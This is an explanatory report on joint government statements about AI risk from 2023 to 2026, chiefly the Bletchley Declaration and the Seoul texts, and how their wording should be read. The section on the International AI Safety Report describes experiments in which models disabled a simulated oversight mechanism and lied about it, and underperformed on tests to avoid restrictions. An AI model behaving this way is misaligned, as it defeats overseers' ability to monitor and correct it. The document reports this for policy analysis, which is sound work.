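# Government statements on shared AI risk, from Bletchley (2023) to Paris (2025)

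## What kinds of statement governments make about AI risk

Since November 2023, governments have issued a series of joint statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first was the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also produced statements. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. None of these texts is a treaty. The American and Chinese presidents have also discussed AI at several of their meetings.

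Government statements on AI risk differ in who writes them and in what a government has to do for its name to appear beside them. The United States and China lead the development of AI and are rivals in much else, so a sentence on AI risk that both accept may be a sign that they see the same threat. A phrase in a host's summary is much weaker evidence of this than the same phrase in a declaration.

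### The dangers in question

Much of this diplomacy concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in November 2023. A general-purpose model can write, program and translate, among other tasks. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", as well as specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm. "Today's" could refer to November 2023, in which case a great many later models also qualify, but frontier AI usually means only the newest few models at any given time.

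*Misuse* is deliberate harmful use of AI by people, where the harm comes from the instructions the system follows. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, gives the example of a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot correct or stop it. One of the ministers' examples is a model that replicates itself without human permission. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A government may worry about terrorists using a capable chatbot and still regard self-copying software as science fiction, so we learn little from its agreement that AI is risky unless we know which risk it meant.

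### Declarations and ministerial statements

A declaration is a text that several governments endorse together and that creates no legal duty. A US State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, lists the Atlantic Charter of 1941 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 among its examples of such texts. According to the memorandum, whether a document is binding depends on whether the governments intended to bind themselves, not on its title. Lawyers infer that intent from the wording, the circumstances and the explanations that the governments gave. For example, in the 1970s the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a joint communiqué saying, in effect, that the International Court of Justice should resolve their countries' dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. When Greece took the case there, the court did not accept that the communiqué gave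 it jurisdiction.

The International Law Commission, a UN body that works to codify international law, is now drafting guidance on non-binding texts of this kind. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a working definition (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*): a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The committee calls the governments involved "participants" rather than "parties", which is a treaty term. It included "as such" because a non-binding text can still have legal uses, for instance as evidence of how states interpret a treaty.

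The statements are political promises. A government can abandon one without legal penalty, and the others can respond only by political means. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 1975, in testimony quoted in the State Department memorandum, that American good faith was still at stake in such assurances, but only "so long as the circumstances that gave rise to them continue". This condition matters for the AI statements because Joe Biden's administration endorsed those of 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump's took office in January 2025.

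Endorsing a declaration requires very little of a government, so it is weak evidence of what that government believes. The Bletchley text ends with a list of "the countries represented" (28 countries and the European Union) rather than a signature page, and a note says that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. A government that dislikes a summit text can keep its name off, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in February 2025, and a refusal may be stronger evidence of its views.

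A ministerial statement works the same way, but ministers agree it instead of leaders. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders in Seoul agreed a declaration on 21 May 2024 and ministers agreed a separate statement the next day. The leaders represented ten countries and the European Union. The ministers represented 27 countries and the European Union, and their statement is longer and more technical. "Seoul" can therefore refer to more than one agreement, and the lists of names differ.

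### Chair's summaries and readouts

The host of a summit often publishes a chair's summary, for which it alone is responsible and which other governments do not endorse. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts said they had included points that were priorities for the UK. They credited most views to "participants" or "several attendees", so readers cannot tell who held them, and it would be a mistake to quote the summary as the view of China or the United States. The hosts also wrote that participants had recognised "loss of control" as a particularly pressing harm. The governments did not use that phrase in the Bletchley Declaration, where they wrote of "unintended issues of control".

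A chair's statement can also cover fewer countries than attended the summit. On the second day at Bletchley, the UK government issued *Safety Testing* (2023) on behalf of a meeting between companies and the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. China attended the summit but was not in that group, so it is inaccurate to say that "the Bletchley countries" agreed on government testing of new models.

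A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, and the other side usually publishes its own. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit and the Chinese State Council's account described the same two results, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel of communication for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The quoted sentences match almost word for word, except that the American version has "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". This suggests that officials had agreed the wording in advance. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, and does not mean AI beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*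 (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

Readers of a readout need to check who made each statement. In the Chinese account of the next meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports some points that the two sides agreed on, some that Xi made and a few that Trump made. It attributes to Xi a call for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control, but attributes nothing on AI to Trump. The account is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants the public to hear, but it provides no evidence that Washington accepted Xi's call.

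Small differences in wording between readouts can be deliberate. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, some commentators accused American officials of copying a Chinese slogan about "strategic stability". Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"* answered that the White House had used a longer formula. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By November, Xinhua reported, Xi was describing the relationship as one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which looks like wording the Chinese side took from the American text.

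### General Assembly resolutions

A UN General Assembly resolution begins with a sponsor, the member state that writes the first draft. Other states can co-sponsor it, which is the strongest support a government can show short of writing the text. The Assembly then adopts the draft by vote or by consensus. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* puts the share adopted by consensus at roughly 80%. The resolution is a recommendation to member states and is not legally binding, but it has a political weight that summit texts lack, because all 193 members take part.

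Consensus here means only that nobody formally objected or asked for a vote, not that everyone agreed. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly takes decisions, gives some of the reasons why a government lets a text through. It may have no strong view, or it may have considerable objections but give way to a large majority, even though it would have found it hard to vote for the text. As more delegations settle, pressure grows on those still holding out. Governments with doubts can state them for the record. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, describes how France once let a recommendation on a draft convention pass by consensus but asked for the report to include its statement that this in no way prejudiced its position on the convention.

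A UN legal opinion quoted by UNCITRAL distinguishes adoption "without a vote", which can mean only that delegations did not object, from adoption "by consensus", which implies that they worked towards the text together and are closer to agreeing with it. A member that stays silent still counts as having taken part. Co-sponsorship and the statements delegations make around the adoption are therefore better evidence of what a government thinks about AI than the adoption itself.

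### How consensus drafting changes a phrase

Governments negotiate the wording of both summit declarations and Assembly resolutions. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* describes how delegations start with a range of possible wordings, strike out any that a participant cannot accept, and look for an answer among the rest. In an informal meeting, a facilitator takes them through the draft line by line, and one delegation's objection is enough to keep an amendment out. According to the training guide by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2023), the delegations can then find a different version that meets the objection, or the proposer can withdraw the amendment.

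In a hypothetical negotiation, one delegation proposes the words "advanced AI is likely to escape human control". Another calls this speculation, so the facilitator suggests replacing "is likely to" with "may". Someone then asks to remove "escape". The objections stop once the line reads "advanced AI may raise issues of control", although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Delegations can also leave a phrase vague on purpose. In *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, a chapter on how negotiations end, Troitskiy argues that ambiguity about an important point sometimes helps the parties close a deal. His cases include the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal. The AI texts have plenty of wording that each government can read in its own way. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, once in a promise to "identify, understand and as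 appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each government to decide whether acting is appropriate. In the September 2026 announcements, neither side's sentence on the new channel defines an "incident", which could be a laboratory accident, a cyberattack or a model that its developer can no longer control.

UNCITRAL notes the common complaint that consensus yields the "lowest common denominator" of the participants' positions. If so, every participant in a consensus statement was prepared to say at least that much in public, and some may believe a good deal more. The finished text does not show which participants do, or which phrases were stronger in earlier versions. Finding out requires earlier drafts or accounts from people who were present at the negotiations.

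A government that objects to a summit statement can decline to sign it, so the host can choose between stronger language and more signatories. A UN General Assembly resolution, by contrast, goes before every member state, so its sponsor can either soften the draft until nobody objects or put it to a vote and give up the appearance of unity.

### Acknowledging, assessing and prioritising

In statements on AI risk, governments mostly *acknowledge* dangers, meaning they accept that the dangers are possible. The governments at Bletchley agreed that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they gave no probability. A government that puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade at one in ten and another that puts it at one in ten thousand could both honestly endorse that sentence.

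To *assess* a danger is to judge how likely, severe and urgent it is. The published texts contain little assessment of this kind. The Bletchley governments used the words "especially urgent" to describe the need to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible responses, but a government can support that work without having a settled view of the threat.

To *prioritise* is to rank the danger against other aims, such as economic growth, military strength or staying ahead of a rival. Two governments that assess the danger identically can still rank it differently. One that thinks a catastrophe fairly likely may continue developing AI because it fears even more that the other will succeed first. Joint texts tend not to include such rankings. The ministers in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and did not say which should take precedence when they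 conflict. Participants at Bletchley did not agree on how to rank the risks themselves. The UK government reported "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Governments show their priorities more clearly through what they will and will not trade away. On the day in November 2026 when Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes between the United States and China over AI chips and export controls remained open.

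### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park:** 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- **21 March 2024, New York:** the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI that the United States sponsored.
- **14 May 2024, Geneva:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI risk.
- **21–22 May 2024, Seoul:** leaders agree the Seoul Declaration, and ministers a separate statement.
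- **1 July 2024, New York:** the General Assembly adopts a second resolution on AI, which China sponsored.
- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **10–11 February 2025, Paris:** a summit ends with a statement that the United States and the United Kingdom do not endorse.
- **February 2026, New Delhi:** India hosts the next summit in the series, which produces the New Delhi declaration.
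- **May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi meet on the first visit to China by a US president since 2017.
- **24 September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi meet (the date is from The News International's *US, China agree on AI 'communication channel' after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)), and their governments then announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi meet again, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

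## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people came, including ministers, company executives and academics. The governments agreed to the Declaration on the first day. The testing agreement between companies and a smaller group of governments came on the second day, along with a plan for a scientific report on AI risk, which China still supports.

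### The invitation to China

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China despite objections from within his own party. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) names his predecessor, Liz Truss, among the critics. Other lawmakers questioned whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers.

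There was also a more self-interested case for inviting China. Several leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, seemed likely to stay away. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published before the summit, argued that China's presence would help the UK assert a role in global AI governance.

Relations between the United States and China were strained at the time of the summit. On 17 October the US Department of Commerce had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chinese foreign ministry had accused the United States of violating the principles of a market economy. At the opening session two weeks later, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared a stage with China's representative, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui.

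### The wording on risk

The governments included "relevant specific narrow AI" in their definition of frontier AI, alongside general-purpose models. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as predicting the structure of proteins. Its inclusion was probably a late addition. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a British government paper from October, gives the UK's pre-summit definition, which is almost the same but covers only general-purpose models. The wider definition makes sense if the worry is biological weapons, since a specialised biology model could be dangerous without having general abilities. But the governments did not explain "relevant", so they could still disagree about whether the Declaration covers a particular tool.

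Almost everything in the Bletchley Declaration about severe danger is in one paragraph. It states that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", hedging the claim about misuse with both "may" and "potential". It links the issues of control to "alignment with human intent". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users want. An issue of control could therefore be a chatbot ignoring an instruction, which was already common in 2023, or a system resisting being shut down, which was still mostly theoretical. Because the phrase covers both, a delegation that believed only in the first kind of problem had no reason to object to it.

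The governments then attributed these issues partly to the fact that the models' capabilities "are not fully understood" and are hard to predict. This sentence has attracted less attention than the others, but it is the least hedged in the paragraph. It is also the closest the Declaration comes to a joint assessment, although the governments were assessing their own lack of knowledge. That may be why so much of what they then promised was research.

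The governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify. The declaration's best-known sentence comes next: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It covers both misuse and accidents without indicating which is more likely. The governments also did not define "catastrophic", which could describe either a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for a week or the death of everyone on Earth.

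Journalists overstated the Declaration's warning. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The governments did not write "to humanity", nor did they use the words "existential" or "extinction" anywhere in the Declaration. Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, an article on a Chinese state-run news site, also added "to humanity" and said that the Declaration was a response to fears about a threat to human survival. The article thus told Chinese readers that their government had agreed to a more alarming statement than it had. An official who disliked the idea of catastrophic AI risk would probably have wanted the warning understated, so the article is weak evidence that Beijing was comfortable with the idea.

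The Declaration uses the phrase "national circumstances" twice. The governments agreed that their safety policies might differ according to national circumstances and legal frameworks, and that countries could classify and categorise the risks on the same basis. China and the United States could therefore sort AI dangers quite differently and both still act within the Declaration.

The rest of the Declaration is much broader. It opens with the benefits of AI for health, education and the climate, then lists concerns including fairness, privacy, bias and human rights. The governments called all of these concerns "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. A delegation that cared mainly about biased hiring software, or about poorer countries' access to technology, could find its own priority in the text and accept the paragraph on catastrophe as reflecting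 other delegations' priorities.

### Commitments and omissions

The governments agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies and others developing the most powerful systems, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

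The governments created no new institution. The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" occurs four times, in the passages on cooperation, frontier risks, the research network and global dialogue. Their promise to meet again was the easiest to check, and they kept it in Seoul the following May. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announces the fifth summit in the series for June 2027.

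The Declaration does not estimate how likely any of the dangers are, although people at the summit discussed the question. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, one of which, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, dealt with loss of control. According to the summary, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. The group also raised the possibility of pausing some parts of frontier development. This roundtable summary is a better guide than the Declaration to what informed people thought about loss of control in 2023, but, like the chair's summary, it does not commit the governments that attended.

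The Declaration also sets no capability threshold at which a government would have to test a model, delay it or stop it. The participants had discussed bolder ideas here too. In the chair's summary, the UK government lists a rule that developers must prove a model safe before deploying it, "gates" that a model would have to pass once it reached certain capabilities, government testing during training, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants left these for later summits. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what would count as breaking the Declaration, and the governments gave nobody the job of checking.

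The declaration contains nothing on military uses of AI. The hosts recorded that the subject was not a main topic on either day, although the UK and others welcomed a conference on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had organised that February. The declaration also leaves out chips and export controls, the sharpest dispute over AI between the United States and China at the time. Omitting the subjects on which the two countries most obviously disagreed probably made it much easier for both to agree to the rest.

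### Wu's speech and Beijing's account

Wu told the opening session that China was willing to improve dialogue on AI safety "with all sides" and to contribute to an international system of governance. He also said that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to an official translation quoted by Reuters. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, told Henshall that he took this as a reference to the chip restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and run them. Drexel pointed out that China benefits from open release, while some in the West had begun to worry that it would give dangerous models to people who would misuse them.

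On the same day, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, where the discussion came closer to the Western worry. According to its summary, published by the UK government, open models have benefits for research, but nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release. The summary also states that nobody should skip or rush safety testing because of the benefits a model might bring. These were the conclusions of a mixed group under an academic chair, so they are no guide to Chinese policy, but they do suggest that the Chinese participants at Bletchley had more than one view of the subject.

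The Chinese government's account was mostly about who should govern AI. In a Xinhua report, republished by Belt and Road Portal as *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation says AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity, and calls for better control of risks and a larger role for developing countries. CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's international channel, used almost identical sentences, so this was presumably the official line. China Daily reported that Wu used his speech to present the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China had launched in Beijing a fortnight earlier.

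Comparing the Initiative with the Declaration helps show what China conceded at Bletchley. The Chinese text, in the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), calls for AI that is safer, more reliable and more controllable, and for joint efforts to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing it. Beijing had therefore already accepted, in general terms, most of what the Declaration says about misuse and control. However, the Initiative's opening describes the risks only as unpredictable and the challenges as complex, which is milder than the Declaration's "catastrophic".

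The Initiative also includes points that the Declaration does not. It gives development and security equal weight, and opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It calls for states, and major powers above all, to be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI. Britain named the Initiative in its chair's summary as one of several examples of work elsewhere, but the governments did not include it in the Declaration.

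China apparently still uses the Initiative, which it wrote alone, to set out its general position on AI. It submitted the Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in a document dated November 2025, UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025).

### Was China left out of the second day?

On Thursday 2 November, Reuters reported that Chinese representatives had not taken part in the second day's talks. The next day, the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the Thursday, although he was missing from the official handshakes, the group photograph and Britain's list of "like-minded" participants.

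The British government did little to clear this up. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the Wednesday that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join". A government spokesperson would not discuss individual countries' attendance. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been shut out, he did not answer directly and said he had achieved what he wanted. Reuters also mentioned protocol as a possible explanation, since Wu was junior to the other participants that day.

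The ministry's version is plausible. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on the second day, lists China among the countries that had agreed to support a scientific report. China therefore had a part in one of the day's two main results, although this does not establish that Wu attended any particular session.

China did not take part in the other result, the testing agreement. None of the ten companies named in the UK government's statement on the agreement was Chinese. The governments that joined planned to have models tested before and after release, including for dangers to national security. They would share the results where it was safe, and work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". It is not clear whether the hosts kept China out or China turned the agreement down.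 The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the proposal.

The day before, the two rivals had jointly acknowledged a danger without having to reveal anything. Testing for national-security risks, however, would have meant showing each other what their most advanced models could do, which governments may refuse to do even when they agree about a danger.

### A breakthrough, or wording loose enough for anyone?

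Sunak presented the Declaration as a vindication of his decision to invite China. He said some people had told him not to, and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it: "Both were wrong." Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that the invitation mattered because China and the United States were the two main developers of frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later called the invitation a politically challenging but "ultimately correct decision".

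Rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger that each of them fears, so optimists can think cooperation is possible even if relations between the two countries are not improving. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. This is a good argument that cooperation on AI is possible, but it does not help much in interpreting the Declaration. Agreeing to the treaty meant accepting binding limits backed by inspections, while the governments at Bletchley accepted no limits.

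Drexel thought that seeing Bletchley as the two countries coming together would "miss the forest for the trees". He said the United States had declared something close to economic war on China's AI industry. He also suggested reasons why Beijing might join AI safety talks without being very worried about safety. Talks could buy time for China to develop its own models. If Chinese leaders concluded that the chip restrictions made it impossible to keep up, they might even want strict international rules to slow the Americans down. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* argued that the polite discussions covered up wide differences over the future of AI and produced no clear steps towards regulation.

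There were some signs of real concern in China. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics, including Andrew Yao, one of the country's most famous computer scientists, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel guessed that they had cleared it with officials first, which would make it more significant. The summit also seems to have had an effect inside China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of well-connected Chinese experts afterwards set up a body that could take part in international discussions of frontier risks, although AI safety remained secondary to economic growth.

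The sceptics are right that the Declaration's wording demanded little, and Beijing had already published much of the content in its own words. But from November 2023 neither government could easily dismiss the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI as the other side's propaganda, because both had endorsed the Declaration. Sunak's decision to invite China may be stronger evidence of sincere belief than any country's endorsement, since it lost him some support in his own party.

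### The International AI Safety Report

The governments' promise to build a shared understanding of the evidence is the part of the Declaration that has lasted best. The statement of 2 November put Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, in charge of a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. A group of academics would write it, with advice from a panel of government representatives, and the UK would provide the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

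An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, according to the newsletter item *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published the first of two shorter updates, they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow for the subject. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

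The United States and China both backed the 2024 and 2025 editions. For the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 29 countries nominated members of the advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 include China and every other country that endorsed the Declaration at the summit except the United States. The other two are Mexico and New Zealand.

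Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. Whether they objected to the contents is unclear. The Trump administration was leaving other international bodies and agreements, including the World Health Organization, so the decision may reflect its view of international cooperation more than its view of AI risk.

China has also backed only a process for collecting evidence, and it remains free to disagree with any of the findings. China Daily correctly reported that China was among the countries and organisations that had nominated or supported the experts behind the 2026 edition. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the views are not necessarily those of the governments that supported the work. Ministers from the UK and India contributed forewords,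 but no Chinese official did.

### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues are far more specific about control than the governments were at Bletchley. They use "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. This excludes a misbehaving chatbot, which could have counted as an "issue of control" in 2023.

For such a scenario to occur, they write, three conditions must hold at once. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use those abilities harmfully, either because somebody directs it to or because it has acquired goals its developers did not intend. And people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform where it could copy itself. A capable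 system with bad goals would be much less dangerous if it had little access to the outside world.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes all such tests harder to trust. However, the models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and AI agents tended to lose track of long tasks.

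The report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, although they were improving in the relevant areas. It used evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later models can do much more on their own, so the conclusion may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

Experts still disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others find such a catastrophe implausible because they think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it, so more data on today's models can narrow the dispute but is unlikely to settle it soon.

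This limits how much the report can help governments agree. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that the original idea was "to build a shared evidence base", because there had been little consensus even on the technical facts. Officials in Washington and Beijing could accept all the evidence in the report and still side with different experts on how likely the worst outcomes are. Bengio is more hopeful, and said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest", since each wants the other to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons.

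Bengio also co-chairs a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers subjects from the economy to child safety, as well as the risks of advanced systems. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

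## The Seoul statements, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than Bletchley and partly online, and the hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda alongside safety. Governments agreed on three texts, one of which, the ministers' statement, is far more specific about dangerous AI than the Bletchley Declaration. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement.

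### The three texts

| Text | Date | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the European Union |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | All of the above, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates |

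The leaders met by video link for less than two hours. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* records that Australia did not attend but joined the outcome document. The official text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), gives little indication of what the leaders feared, because they mentioned a "broad range of risks" without describing any. They also called for AI to protect "democratic values" and backed a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 had produced the year before.

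The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test and study advanced models. The leaders intended the institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and develop tests together. They also wanted to build a network of institutes "among key partners", but did not name the partners. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted this as one of the summit's real achievements in *The AI Seoul Summit*, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had all announced institutes of their own.

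### Severe risks in the ministers' text

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wrote of "severe risks" instead of repeating the word "catastrophic" from Bletchley. The new term sounds milder, but they gave examples of what a model would have to do to pose such a risk.

The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They cited the treaties that ban both kinds of weapon, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Governments could easily accept this example because it covered only such groups, so none of them had to discuss what AI might do for its own weapons programmes.

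The word "meaningfully" is hard to interpret. A chatbot that explains what a nerve agent is helps a terrorist no more than an encyclopaedia would, while one that can work out why a novice's synthesis failed might help a great deal. The ministers did not say where between these cases meaningful help begins. Researchers have the same problem with "meaningful uplift", a similar phrase in the technical literature. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, the phrase describes a real concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

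The ministers also recognised that a model could pose severe risks through its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said it might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, but the Seoul wording is hard to read that way. Because it says "capability or propensity", the Seoul wording would cover a model that could deceive its overseers but never tries to, as well as one that tries but does it badly.

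The wording is still heavily hedged. The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, and they asked for more empirical data on highly agentic models, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. But in the sentence asking for data, they also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models, without a "may" or "could".

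### What the ministers promised on thresholds

The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They suggested that governments and their partners define the capabilities that could pose severe risks and measure whether a model has them. Assessors could then consider how people might use or misuse the model, how many people it would reach and how well its safeguards withstand attack.

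The ministers did not settle whether "without appropriate mitigations" refers to what a model could do with no safeguards or to a model whose safeguards are too weak. Under the first reading, a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be over the threshold even if it normally refused to. This reading makes sense because safeguards can fail and users of an open model can often remove them.

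The governments also did not call any level of risk "unacceptable" or "intolerable", and they did not say what should happen to a model that crosses a threshold. A government could ban it or only ask for better safeguards. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished company thresholds from government ones in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

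A government could have kept its promise by attending a few meetings. The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

### China at the ministers' meeting

According to the official records, China attended the summit but did not endorse the ministerial statement. The UK government's participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, of which only China's is missing from the statement. That list covers both days, but *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, places China at the ministers' sessions on 22 May. According to the British press release on the statement, Chinese representatives attended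 in person and joined that day's discussions on AI safety.

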